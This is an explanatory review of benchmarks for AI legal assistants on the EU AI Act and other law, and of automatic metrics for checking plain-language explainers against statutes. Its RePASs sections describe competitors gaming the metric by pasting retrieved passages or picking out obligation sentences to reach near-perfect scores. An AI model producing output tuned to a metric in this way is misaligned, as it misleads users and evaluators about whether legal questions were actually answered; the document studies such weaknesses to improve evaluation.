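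In easy mode, each system received only the question. In hard mode, the question followed a scripted conversation of nine questions and answers about the Act. The user then objected that the system's answer might contain hallucinations and asked again, and only the second answer counted. One scripted answer weakens an obligation in the Act by telling the user that providers "should" keep logs, where Article 19 uses "shall".

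### What the systems scored

| System | Loose, easy mode | Strict, easy mode | Strict, hard mode | Expected references cited, easy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 95% | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 95% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Pharos Labs | 95% | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 94% | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| Antifragile AI | 90% | 81% | 80% | 71% |
| Anonymous company | 89% | 81% | 85% | 68% |
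| Unnamed search model | 84% | 71% | 77% | 54% |
| Anonymous university lab | 72% | 63% | 62% | 66% |

In easy mode, the top four systems were within about one question of each other. Virgolin and colleagues report that Ansvar AI and Pharos Labs were the only entrants to beat all three baselines in both modes, based on an overall score that also covers brevity, references, tone and speed. On the content of the answers alone, GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval did as well as the two specialised products in easy mode and slightly better in hard mode. The specialised products' main advantage was shorter answers with fewer unnecessary references, which saves a reviewer time but doesn't make the answers more likely to be right.

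The checklists have about 288 points. In easy mode, Pharos Labs missed about 13 of them across 12 questions, so a typical failed answer was right on all but one point, which its readers would have had little reason to suspect.

Across all systems, questions that the author had rated as hard had a strict failure rate of 31 percent, compared with 16 or 17 percent for the rest. Hard questions also had about twice as many points as easy ones, and difficulty no longer had a significant effect once Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of points. This fits the earlier calculation of how small error rates add up.

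After the user's objection in hard mode, the unnamed search model improved by about six points and the anonymous company's assistant by about five, while GPT-5.5 with web search lost four. Telling an assistant that it may be wrong could therefore improve a poor answer or spoil a good one, and the user usually can't tell whether the answer was good.

Tone did not indicate quality either. The judge rated 99 percent of the answers professional and clear, including those from the system that failed more than a third of the questions.

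### The questions that most systems failed

Eight systems answered each question in two modes, and each answer was marked in three rounds, giving 48 judgments per question. The total of 42 in one passage of the paper can't be right, because one question has 45 failures. The three rounds rarely differed, so a question with 39 failures had about 13 wrong answers out of 16.

The table lists the ten questions with the most failures. They make up 9 percent of the test but more than a third of the failed judgments, and they include at least seven of the 12 questions that Pharos Labs failed in easy mode. Two assistants would therefore often make the same mistake, so asking one to confirm the other's answer would be a weak check.

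| Question, shortened | Failures out of 48 | What the judge marked as wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use high-risk? | 45 | "Not necessarily" instead of "no" | Mostly taste |
| Is a system that detects decision-making patterns for a listed use high-risk? | 43 | "Not necessarily" instead of "no" | Mostly taste |
| We want to use our high-risk system for something that isn't high-risk. Must we keep logs? | 39 | Applying the duty to keep logs to the new use | Scope error |
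| A contractor rebrands a vendor's system and runs it. Which rules should it read? | 39 | Leaving out the duties of deployers | Category error, dropped duty |
| When may a provider process sensitive data to correct bias? | 36 | Leaving out compliance with data protection law | Dropped condition |
| Does the Act apply to high-risk systems already on the market? | 36 | Leaving out certain large EU databases and IT systems | Dropped exception |
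| What are the Act's risk categories? | 33 | Listing "limited risk" without noting that it isn't a legal term | Category error |
| What must a deployer do if a system may present a risk? | 30 | Leaving out which risks count | Dropped condition |
| Must I keep logs if a powerful model checks emails for payment confirmations? | 30 | Hedging on whether the use is high-risk | Mostly taste |
| A provider learns of a risk. Must it investigate, take corrective action, or both? | 28 | Requiring corrective action only if the system breaks the Act | Disputable |

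The clearest legal error was on the contractor question. The contractor runs a region's gas supply, licenses an AI system from a vendor, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The rebranding makes it a provider under Article 25, and it is also a deployer because it uses the system itself. Pharos Labs' answer listed the provider's duties in Article 16 but left out the deployer's duties in Article 26. A contractor who followed that answer could prepare all the provider's paperwork and still not assign trained staff to oversee the system. The systems seem to have treated the two roles as alternatives.

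In the question about a deployer's response to risk, the missing qualifier comes from a cross-reference in Article 26(5), which uses "risk" in the sense of Article 79, limiting it to risks such as those to health, safety or fundamental rights. An answer that mentions only "a risk" could lead the logistics company to suspend its recruitment tool and notify the authorities because the tool might slow down hiring. The error is partly due to the question, which also omits the qualifier, so a system that repeated its wording would fail.

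"Limited risk" is a different kind of mistake, because it probably comes from an official explanation. The European Commission tells the public that the Act has four risk levels, including limited risk. This is what Blank and Osofsky call simplexity. The error may do little harm to a business that only wants an overview. It matters more if the business searches the Act for the duties of "limited-risk systems", finds none, and concludes that it has no duties. A chatbot's provider would then overlook the transparency duties in Article 50.

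### Where the answer key is open to doubt

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures over "not necessarily" may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. There is also a stronger, legal argument for the hedge. A system for a listed use can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The scripted conversation in hard mode includes this rule. If the logistics company's tool sorts applications and also profiles the applicants, the correct answer would be "not necessarily" rather than "no".

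The hedge about payment confirmations is harder to defend, because the question gave the facts and nothing in them suggests a high-risk use. "Not normally high-risk unless it falls within a high-risk category" isn't false, but it leaves the person who asked to work out whether the use is high-risk.

On the question about logs for a new use, the answer from Pharos Labs was that the logistics company must keep the logs for at least six months. The answer key treats this as a scope error because the duty covers only high-risk systems. But Article 26(6) applies to the system, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intended. If the company started ranking supplier brochures with its recruitment tool, a lawyer could argue that the tool was still high-risk and that the company still had to keep its logs. The Pharos Labs answer may therefore be defensible.

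The answer key on corrective action is also disputable. In the 2024 text, one paragraph of Article 20 requires immediate corrective action when a system breaks the Act, and another requires an immediate investigation when a system presents a risk. The answer the judge rejected follows that division quite closely.

These doubts affect the scores only slightly. If the two "not necessarily" questions counted as correct, Pharos Labs' strict score in easy mode would rise from 89 to at most 91 percent.

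Another error, which may be larger, could have made the scores too high. The judge checked only the points on the checklist, so an answer could contain all of them, add an invented duty and still pass. Virgolin and colleagues did not measure such additions. They also did not check whether each answer followed from the passages the system had retrieved, because entrants would have had to reveal how their products work. A strict score of 90 percent therefore means that 90 percent of answers contained what the key required, though some of those may also have contained false statements.

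The organisers have some interest in the outcome, since a regulatory consultancy can benefit from the message that companies should evaluate AI assistants carefully. They may also have unintentionally favoured GPT models, because the judge came from the same developer as two of the baselines and the author refined the checklists while looking at answers from GPT-5.4 and other models.

### A test of the law as it stood in May 2026

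The answer key follows the AI Act as of 1 May 2026, but the organisers tested entrants until about mid-August, by which time the AI Omnibus was in force. At least three of the questions have since changed their answers:

- The question on sensitive data cites Article 10(5), which Article 4a has replaced.
- The question on systems already on the market uses the old cut-off date of 2 August 2026.
- An industrial robot's manufacturer asks whether its AI module needs an assessment under the AI Act. The key cites the Act's rules on assessments and on the EU database, but few of the Act's articles still apply to high-risk systems in machinery.

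An assistant that had switched to the amended law in late July could have lost marks for being up to date. A bigger worry for buyers is that an assistant still relying on the 2024 text would score well on these questions. A company that wants to test a product with the published questions should first correct the answer key.

### Legal research tools since 2024

Before the challenge, the best-known evidence came from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of research tools for US lawyers. It tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4 without retrieval. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free". The researchers published their 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad, and ran them between March and May 2024.

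They graded each answer by hand on two properties:

- **Correctness.** An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information.
- **Groundedness.** A correct answer is *misgrounded* if it cites a source that does not support it, and *ungrounded* if it cites nothing for its main claims.

A hallucination is an answer that is either incorrect or misgrounded. This includes answers that link to a real but irrelevant judgment, as well as those that invent cases. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete.

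| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

Two very different products had the same hallucination rate, 17 percent. One of them, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. It gave incomplete answers to most questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

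One of the errors would be serious in an explainer. A Lexis+ AI answer described unauthorised camping on state land as a misdemeanour under Missouri law, but the court in the case it cited had struck that law down.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed and most of the questions were about court decisions rather than duties in statutes. Later tests have had mixed results.

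Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal products and a group of lawyers. All four AI systems scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT did about as well as the specialised products, as GPT-5.5 did in the AI Act challenge. The AI systems struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions. The market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test can't show whether the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

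That weakness is clear in the results of Afane and colleagues, who tested newer survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis on the same 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance they had given STARA. Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the rules that the Department of Labor had listed, but it also reported 596 that were not on the list. It wrongly said that 20 states can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments, often because it had misread a law about child support. An employer using it would mostly see overstated duties. Lexis+ AI reported only 97 unlisted rules but missed 71 percent of the listed ones, so its users would mostly see understated duties.

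Afane and colleagues corrected for the gaps in the Department's list only for STARA, so the commercial tools are probably somewhat better than their figures suggest. In a sample of apparently invented rules, 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were real. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, which left little room to explain what counted as a "yes".

Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the user asked about. When the researchers repeated 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent.

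*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently with newer models. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

### Other tests on EU law

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on a national civil code in French. The systems combined two search methods with four models, the newest of which was GPT-5. Answers were split into single claims, each labeled as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it or neither. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one claim lacked support.

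The rates ranged from 8 percent, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, to 48 percent, for the small model Llama 3 8B on the GDPR. On the GDPR, only 1.5 percent of the claims from GPT-5 with keyword search lacked support, but its answers averaged 18 claims, and 20 percent of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

Das and colleagues also give a narrower rate that counts only contradicted claims. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with the other search method had a narrow rate of 5 percent and a broad rate of 36 percent, so most of its problem claims were unsupported rather than contradicted. The narrow rates may be unreliable, because several on the civil code are higher than the broad ones, which should be impossible under the paper's definitions.

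A legal expert wrote another 142 questions, many of which had a false premise. One such question, from the main test, asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated in 8 of 26 answers to false-premise questions, compared with 5 of 32 answers to general ones. In the Stanford study, by contrast, the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. Some of those premises were absurd, such as that a pedestrian could commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for a solar panel. A business owner's mistaken beliefs about the law are usually more plausible, and an assistant that accepts them may explain how to comply with a duty that doesn't exist.

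*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could put AI products in the right risk class under the AI Act. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote 339 short descriptions of fictional products from prompts based on the Act. A second system, which used retrieval and Mistral Small 3.2, sorted them into four classes. The table shows what share of each class it found (recall) and how often it was right when it chose that class (precision).

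| Class | Descriptions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The system put 71 percent of the minimal-risk products in a stricter class, mostly limited risk. A business that followed its answers would often take on unnecessary duties. The result is hard to interpret because the Act has no "limited" or "minimal" class, so Davvetas and colleagues had to draw the line themselves. They based limited risk partly on Article 10, which sets data rules for high-risk systems. The correct answers also come from the prompts and the model that wrote the descriptions, and not from lawyers who classified them afterwards. One description, of a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, is labelled "high-risk", though Davvetas and colleagues concede that it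 could be prohibited.

The Austrian regulator RTR has a public chatbot on the AI Act that runs on Mistral Small 3, an earlier version of the model in the test. RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* page describes the answers as initial assistance with no legal consequences.

Other studies are narrower. Virgolin and colleagues mention a 2026 test by Tsalera, Pagiatakis and Papadakis with 100 multiple-choice questions on the Act. Multiple-choice questions can show whether a model recognises the right answer, but not whether it would leave out an exception when writing its own. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) has 120 fictional extracts from technical documentation, which legal experts marked for violations of specific articles, so it tests how well a model applies the Act rather than how well it explains it. In *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli et al., 2026), experts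 reviewed a compliance checker on cases such as algorithmic hiring. The checker did well on the central duties, but less well on highly technical content and questions that also involved other laws.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202, mostly on US case law | A false statement, or a source that doesn't support the answer | 17–33% |
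| Afane and colleagues, commercial tools | 1,647, yes or no | The wrong one of two answers | 36–42% |
| Das and colleagues, main test | 317, on the GDPR and a civil code | At least one unsupported claim | 8–48% |
| Davvetas and colleagues | 339 product descriptions | The wrong class out of four | 29% |
| Virgolin and colleagues, easy mode | 110, on the AI Act | At least one missing or wrong point | 10–37% |

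The figures in this table, from 33 percent for Westlaw in 2024 to 10 percent for Ansvar AI in 2026, don't show a trend, because the tests score answers by different standards. Suppose the logistics company asks about its duty to keep logs and an assistant replies, with a citation to Article 26(6), "You must keep the logs for at least six months." This leaves out the condition about control and the exception. In the AI Act challenge, the answer would fail if either was on the checklist. It would probably pass in the test by Magesh and colleagues, who counted incomplete answers as correct if what they contained was true. It would probably also pass in the test by Das and colleagues, since the evidence supports the claim. If the question were only whether the duty exists, yes or no, the answer would be correct.

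Suppose the assistant gives the full rule, with the condition and the exception, but adds that the company must send the logs to the regulator every year. The challenge's judge would pass the answer as long as the checklist was complete. Both Magesh and colleagues and Das and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

Refusals cause a similar problem. A tool that declines every difficult question would have a low hallucination rate in the Stanford study but a very low strict score in the challenge. None of the rates fully account for the date of the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should check whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. By that standard, an answer given in December 2026 that cited the old Article 10(5) would fail, though it could earn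 full marks in the challenge.

Comparisons within one test are safer because every system answered the same questions and was marked the same way. Only the Vals test compared the AI systems with lawyers on the same questions. The AI Act challenge had no human contestants, so it is unclear whether a compliance officer with a copy of the Act would have scored above or below 90 percent.

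## Scoring an explainer by automatic comparison with its source

The AI Act challenge needed a handwritten answer key for each of its 110 questions. A company that generates its own explainers rarely has an answer key, but it has the law, and software can quickly compare each sentence of an explainer with its source provision. The resulting score is meant to indicate how faithful the explainer is, but most such scores measure how similar the two texts are. An explainer can be nearly identical to the law and still misstate it.

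### Word overlap

The simplest scores count shared words. *Token Jaccard* similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, also takes account of word order. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order (*Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, 2026). ROUGE normally compares a summary with one that a person wrote, but the same calculation can compare an explainer with its source text.

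The table shows scores for two fictional explainers of a shortened version of Article 26(6), which reads "Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months." One explainer replaces "must" with "may". The other is a correct plain-language version, "If you use the system, save any records you control for half a year or longer."

| Score | Wrong version ("may") | Correct plain-language version |
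|---|---|---|
| Token Jaccard | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The wrong version shares 12 of 14 distinct words with the source, an overlap of 0.86. The correct version shares only 3 of 25 ("the", "control" and "for"). A company that chose between them by word overlap would publish the wrong one.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization*, about 95 percent of papers proposing legal summarisation methods report ROUGE. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) calls ROUGE and BLEU, a similar word-overlap score, inadequate for legal summaries because they miss paraphrases, factual accuracy and whether a reader can trace a statement to its source. They are especially unsuitable for public explainers, since a good explanation for a café owner has to use different words from the law.

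### Embedding similarity

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that search tools use to find passages, can also show that "records" and "logs" are related. The simplest method compares two sentences by turning each into one list and calculating the cosine between the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

*BERTScore* (2019) describes a finer method that works word by word:

1. A language model produces an embedding for each word or word fragment in both texts, taking the surrounding words into account.
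2. Software calculates the cosine sᵢⱼ between each word *i* of the explainer and each word *j* of the source.
3. It matches every explainer word to the most similar source word. The average of these cosines is the precision.
4. It does the same from the source to the explainer. This average is the recall.
5. It combines the two into one score, F1.

Precision = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Recall = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

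F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of words in the explainer and the source. Low precision suggests that the explainer adds something, and low recall suggests that it omits something.

This works for large changes but not for changes to a single word, because the score is an average over words. Suppose 12 of the 13 words in the sentence above match perfectly and "may" matches "must" with a cosine of 0.80. The average is (12 + 0.80)/13, or 0.985. In practice the cosine could easily be higher, since the two words appear in the same kinds of sentences.

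Some researchers use embeddings from models trained on legal text, as *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection* does with Indian law. This may help with vocabulary, but the score is still an average. Legal training doesn't guarantee good similarity scores either. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that LegalBERT was much worse than keyword search at finding the right passage until they trained it further for that task.

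### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To check an explainer against its source, software runs the model twice, once in each direction. If the explainer doesn't follow from the source, it has probably added or changed something. If the source doesn't follow from the explainer, the explainer has probably left something out.

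Both checks are necessary because one legal statement can entail another without the reverse being true. Under the annotation rules in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with contracts, "must disclose" entails "may disclose", but not the reverse. An explainer that weakens "must" to "may" therefore passes the first check and fails only the second.

The table applies strict logic to the shortened Article 26(6). A real entailment model only estimates these answers and can get them wrong.

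| Explainer | Does it follow from the source? | Does the source follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Deployers **may** keep the logs under their control for at least six months." | Yes | No |
| "Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six **weeks**." | Yes | No |
| "Deployers must keep **all** the logs for at least six months." | No | Yes |
| The full rule, plus "and send them to the regulator once a year" | No | Yes |
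| "**Providers** must keep the logs under their control for at least six months." | No | No |

The third row is an exception to the usual reading because the check for additions catches an omission. Leaving out the condition makes the duty wider. For duties, it is more accurate to say that the first check fails when the explainer demands more than the law, and the second fails when it demands less. Many systems take the lower of the two scores, which covers both cases.

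The second check only makes sense clause by clause. No 500-word summary entails the whole AI Act, so comparing the full texts would flag every summary as incomplete.

Entailment models are also less reliable on legal text. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions in privacy policies, reports that models trained on general text exceed 90 percent accuracy on general tests. One such model reached only 66 percent in a 2023 competition on entailment from statutes. These models are also known to rely on shared words as a shortcut, a weakness they share with the simpler scores.

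### JUDGEBERT, a score trained on human ratings

Beauchemin and colleagues built a metric, JUDGEBERT, to predict human judgment directly. It starts from CamemBERTv2, a French language model with 112 million parameters. It takes the original sentence and the rewrite and produces one score. They trained it on the law students' average ratings of legal meaning in FrJUDGE and repeated the training ten times with different splits of the data.

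JUDGEBERT's scores correlated at 0.74 with the students' averages on sentences it had not trained on (1 would be a perfect correlation). The best existing metric, BERTScore, reached 0.46, though nearly all the existing metrics were built for English and the sentences were French.

Beauchemin and colleagues also ran two sanity checks. A sentence compared with itself should score at least 99 percent, and two unrelated sentences should score at most 1 percent. For the unrelated sentences, they paired sentences from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act with sentences from the province's road safety code that shared few words with them.

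JUDGEBERT failed both checks on all 297 test pairs. JUDGEBERT-DA, a version retrained with 594 identical and unrelated pairs added to the training data, passed both checks every time. Its correlation with the correct scores rose to 0.97.

The 0.97 is less impressive than it appears because the added pairs make up two-thirds of the enlarged data, and identical pairs are easy to tell from unrelated ones. Adding the same pairs raised BERTScore's result from 0.46 to 0.94 without any retraining. The 0.74 from the version that failed both checks is probably the most relevant result.

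Another result needs caution. Beauchemin and colleagues regard scores that are too high as worse than scores that are too low, because they let bad rewrites through. BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82 percent of cases, and JUDGEBERT in none. JUDGEBERT's result is surprising because a model trained to match averages would normally err in both directions. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that JUDGEBERT may have overfitted its small training set, and they didn't test it on other kinds of legal text.

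### LexFlip: changing the law without changing the words

Baral agrees that the two sanity checks are necessary but argues that they prove very little. An unrelated sentence differs from the original in both words and legal meaning, so a score that only counts shared words can do well on both checks. A better test would change the legal meaning while changing very few words.

LexFlip does this with sentences from the same two Quebec statutes. Of its 373 edits, 310 change who is bound, what is covered or how much, and the other 63 swap "and" with "or" or change a legal class. A filter removed edits that produced bad French, so that a metric could not score well just by detecting awkward sentences.

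Baral scores each original sentence *s* against itself, against its edited version *s′* and against an unrelated sentence *u*, and calculates a margin:

Margin = (score(s, s) − score(s, s′)) / (score(s, s) − score(s, u))

The margin is the share of a metric's range that it uses on the legal change. At 0, the edited sentence scores the same as the original, and at 1, it scores as low as an unrelated sentence. For BERTScore with CamemBERTv2, the average scores give:

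(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 / 0.807 = 0.022

For two-way entailment, with the lower of the two directions as the score:

(0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.519 / 0.774 = 0.670

The table gives seven of the 13 scores that Baral tested. The last column gives a separate result, the correlation with the students' ratings in FrJUDGE.

| Score | With itself | With the edited version | With an unrelated sentence | Margin | Correlation with human ratings |
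|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 0.40 |
| Prompted LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 0.76 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.30 |
| LaBSE (sentence embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 0.41 |
| BERTScore, FlauBERT | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.393 | 0.035 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 0.29 |
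| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 0.64 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore metrics had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than the margin for simple word counting. Entailment run in only one direction had a margin of 0.42 or 0.47, so running it in both directions clearly helped.

The entailment score would have failed the check with identical sentences. Every statement follows from itself, but the model gave sentences paired with themselves an average entailment probability of 0.78, and a probability above 0.99 in only 1.3 percent of cases. Baral concludes that developers should report the check but not use it to exclude metrics.

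The similarity scores ranked the original above the edited version every time, while two-way entailment did so 93 percent of the time. This is not much use in practice, because a reviewer has no perfect version to rank the explainer against, and a score of 0.98 by itself would look like a pass.

### Which changes the scores miss

Baral also breaks the results down by type of edit, giving the average margin over all 13 scores rather than detection rates. The averages are low for every type of edit because nine of the scores barely change after any edit, but they still show which changes are hardest to detect.

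| Edit | Sentences | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" removed | 21 | 0.333 |
| "Before" and "after" swapped | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "Must" changed to "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "May" changed to "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "All" changed to "some" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "And" and "or" swapped | 53 | 0.069 |
| "Insurer" and "insured" swapped | 14 | 0.035 |

Swapping the insurer and the insured puts a duty on the wrong party, but it hardly changed the scores. An explainer of Article 26(6) that says "providers" instead of "deployers" could likewise score almost as well as a correct one. Swapping "and" with "or" was also hard to detect.

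### The LLM judge's 6.69 out of ten

Baral gave a language model, deepseek-chat, the FrJUDGE scoring rules and had it rate each pair five times. The model did almost perfectly on the two sanity checks, giving identical sentences 10.00 out of 10 and unrelated ones 1.06. But it gave the edited sentences an average of 6.69, just below the 7 to 10 range that the law students used for accurate rewrites.

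The judge's small margin was largely due to the scoring rules, which deduct one point for any error, however serious. In a comparison of prompts, the margin was 0.42 with these rules and 0.69 with a short instruction that left out the error categories. Repeating the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002.

The judge was also much stricter when "must" became "may" than when "may" became "must", with average scores of 4.72 and 8.02. Both edits change the law, but a reviewer who relied on this judge would approve many sentences that turned a permission into a duty.

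### Why length predicts human ratings

The score in the last row of the table above compares only the lengths of the two sentences. Its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.64, higher than that of any embedding or entailment score, although it had the lowest margin on LexFlip. That correlation was also slightly above the human benchmark of 0.60, which Baral calculated by comparing each student with the average of the other four.

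This is probably because omissions were the most common error for which the students deducted points. Sentences with omissions tend to be shorter, so length predicts the rating without any information about the law. A score that tracked length would not change if "six weeks" replaced "six months", since the number of words is the same.

Across the 13 scores, the rank correlation between agreement with human ratings and detection of legal changes was 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to 0.75. The two could be moderately related or not related at all, so a high correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that a metric detects legal changes.

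### What LexFlip leaves open

LexFlip's edits come from templates, and each makes a single change. Real explainers usually reword a whole sentence, so a misplaced "may" is one of many differences from the source. A developer could also tune a metric to these templates without making it better at anything else. Baral therefore presents the test as a minimum requirement rather than a target.

The bigger gap is that LexFlip has no control with harmless paraphrases. Replacing "must" with "is required to" should hardly change a good metric's score. The entailment score might drop just as much for harmless rewording as for a change in meaning, in which case it would flag most plain-language explainers. Baral also points out that the data used to train entailment models is full of negations and contrasts like "all" and "some". The 0.670 may partly reflect familiarity with those patterns.

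No lawyers rated the edits. Baral assumes that each one changes the law. This is a safe assumption for edits to "must" and "may" but less certain for some changes of "and" to "or". The sentences are all in French and come from two Quebec statutes, while the human ratings are for insurance contracts.

### RePASs, a score for compliance answers

The scores so far compare one sentence with another. An answer to a compliance question often draws on several passages and should include every duty in them. *RegNLP in Action* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs) to evaluate such answers. RePASs has three components, each between 0 and 1.

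**Entailment.** A small entailment model compares each answer sentence *aᵢ* with each sentence *pⱼ* of the retrieved passages. The score takes the best match for each answer sentence and averages these over the *N* sentences of the answer:

E = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(pⱼ entails aᵢ)

**Contradiction.** This works the same way, with the strongest contradiction for each answer sentence:

C = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(pⱼ contradicts aᵢ)

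**Obligation coverage.** A classifier picks out the *M* passage sentences that state obligations. An obligation *oₖ* counts as covered if a second entailment model gives it a probability above 0.7 of following from some sentence of the answer:

OC = covered obligations / M

The final score combines them:

RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) / 3

Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1. It also gives a score of 0.33 to an answer that is unrelated to the passages and so entails, contradicts and covers nothing.

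In the example that Gokhan and colleagues published with material from the regulator's experts, E is 0.7639, C is 0.3336 and every obligation is covered:

(0.7639 − 0.3336 + 1.0000 + 1) / 3 = 2.4303 / 3 = 0.8101

They also report a score of 0.859 for a set of real questions with expert answers, which they treat as a rough upper limit for an automated system. The contradiction score for that set was 0.26. The experts probably did not contradict their own rulebook that often, so the entailment model probably flagged contradictions that weren't there.

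### How competitors gamed RePASs

RIRAG-2025, the competition on Abu Dhabi's financial rules, used RePASs to score its answer-writing part. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Shared Task RIRAG-2025* that GPT-4 Turbo with a basic search scored 0.455.

The team from Athens used RePASs's own obligation classifier to find the important sentences in the retrieved passages, and submitted those sentences as its answers. These answers scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for the human experts on their questions. The team also had a language model write several answers, kept the one with the highest RePASs, and revised it to remove contradictions and cover more obligations. That version scored 0.639.

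Malviya, Dhingra and Singh (2024), in *MST-R*, used an even simpler method, pasting in the retrieved passages whole. This also scored 0.947 on the public questions, while answers written by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41. The pasted text still scored 0.801 after they removed the full stops, which made it one long sentence. An LLM judge that also received the question rated Llama's answers higher, at 3.9 on average against 2.8 for the pasted passages. Malviya's team finished first in the competition with 0.973, apparently also by pasting in passages.

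RePASs doesn't use the question, so a copied passage on the wrong subject can score as well as one that answers the question. The high score is correct in the sense that the copied text is faithful to the passages. But a café owner who asked about allergen records and received three paragraphs of regulation would have no explanation.

The organisers, Gokhan and colleagues, acknowledge that RePASs handles copying badly and suggest penalising excessive verbatim text. But a penalty could make explainers less faithful if it led a model to reword a deadline or an exception, which is often safest to copy exactly.

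### High scores without the rules

Deußer and colleagues tested what happens when a model has no access to the Abu Dhabi rules. They asked two small open models questions about them with and without the retrieved passages, and scored all the answers against those passages.

| Model | Passages in the prompt | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
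| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |
| Teuken-7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |

Both models scored only 0.011 lower without the passages. Deußer and colleagues read the answers written without them and found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

The difference was small because, without the passages, Qwen's coverage fell by 0.132 but its contradiction score also fell by 0.108, which offset most of the loss. A vague answer contains little that a specific rule could contradict. Qwen's entailment score stayed high because the formula needs only one supporting sentence for each statement, and there is usually one for a general remark about compliance. The tests without passages covered only 132 and 89 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

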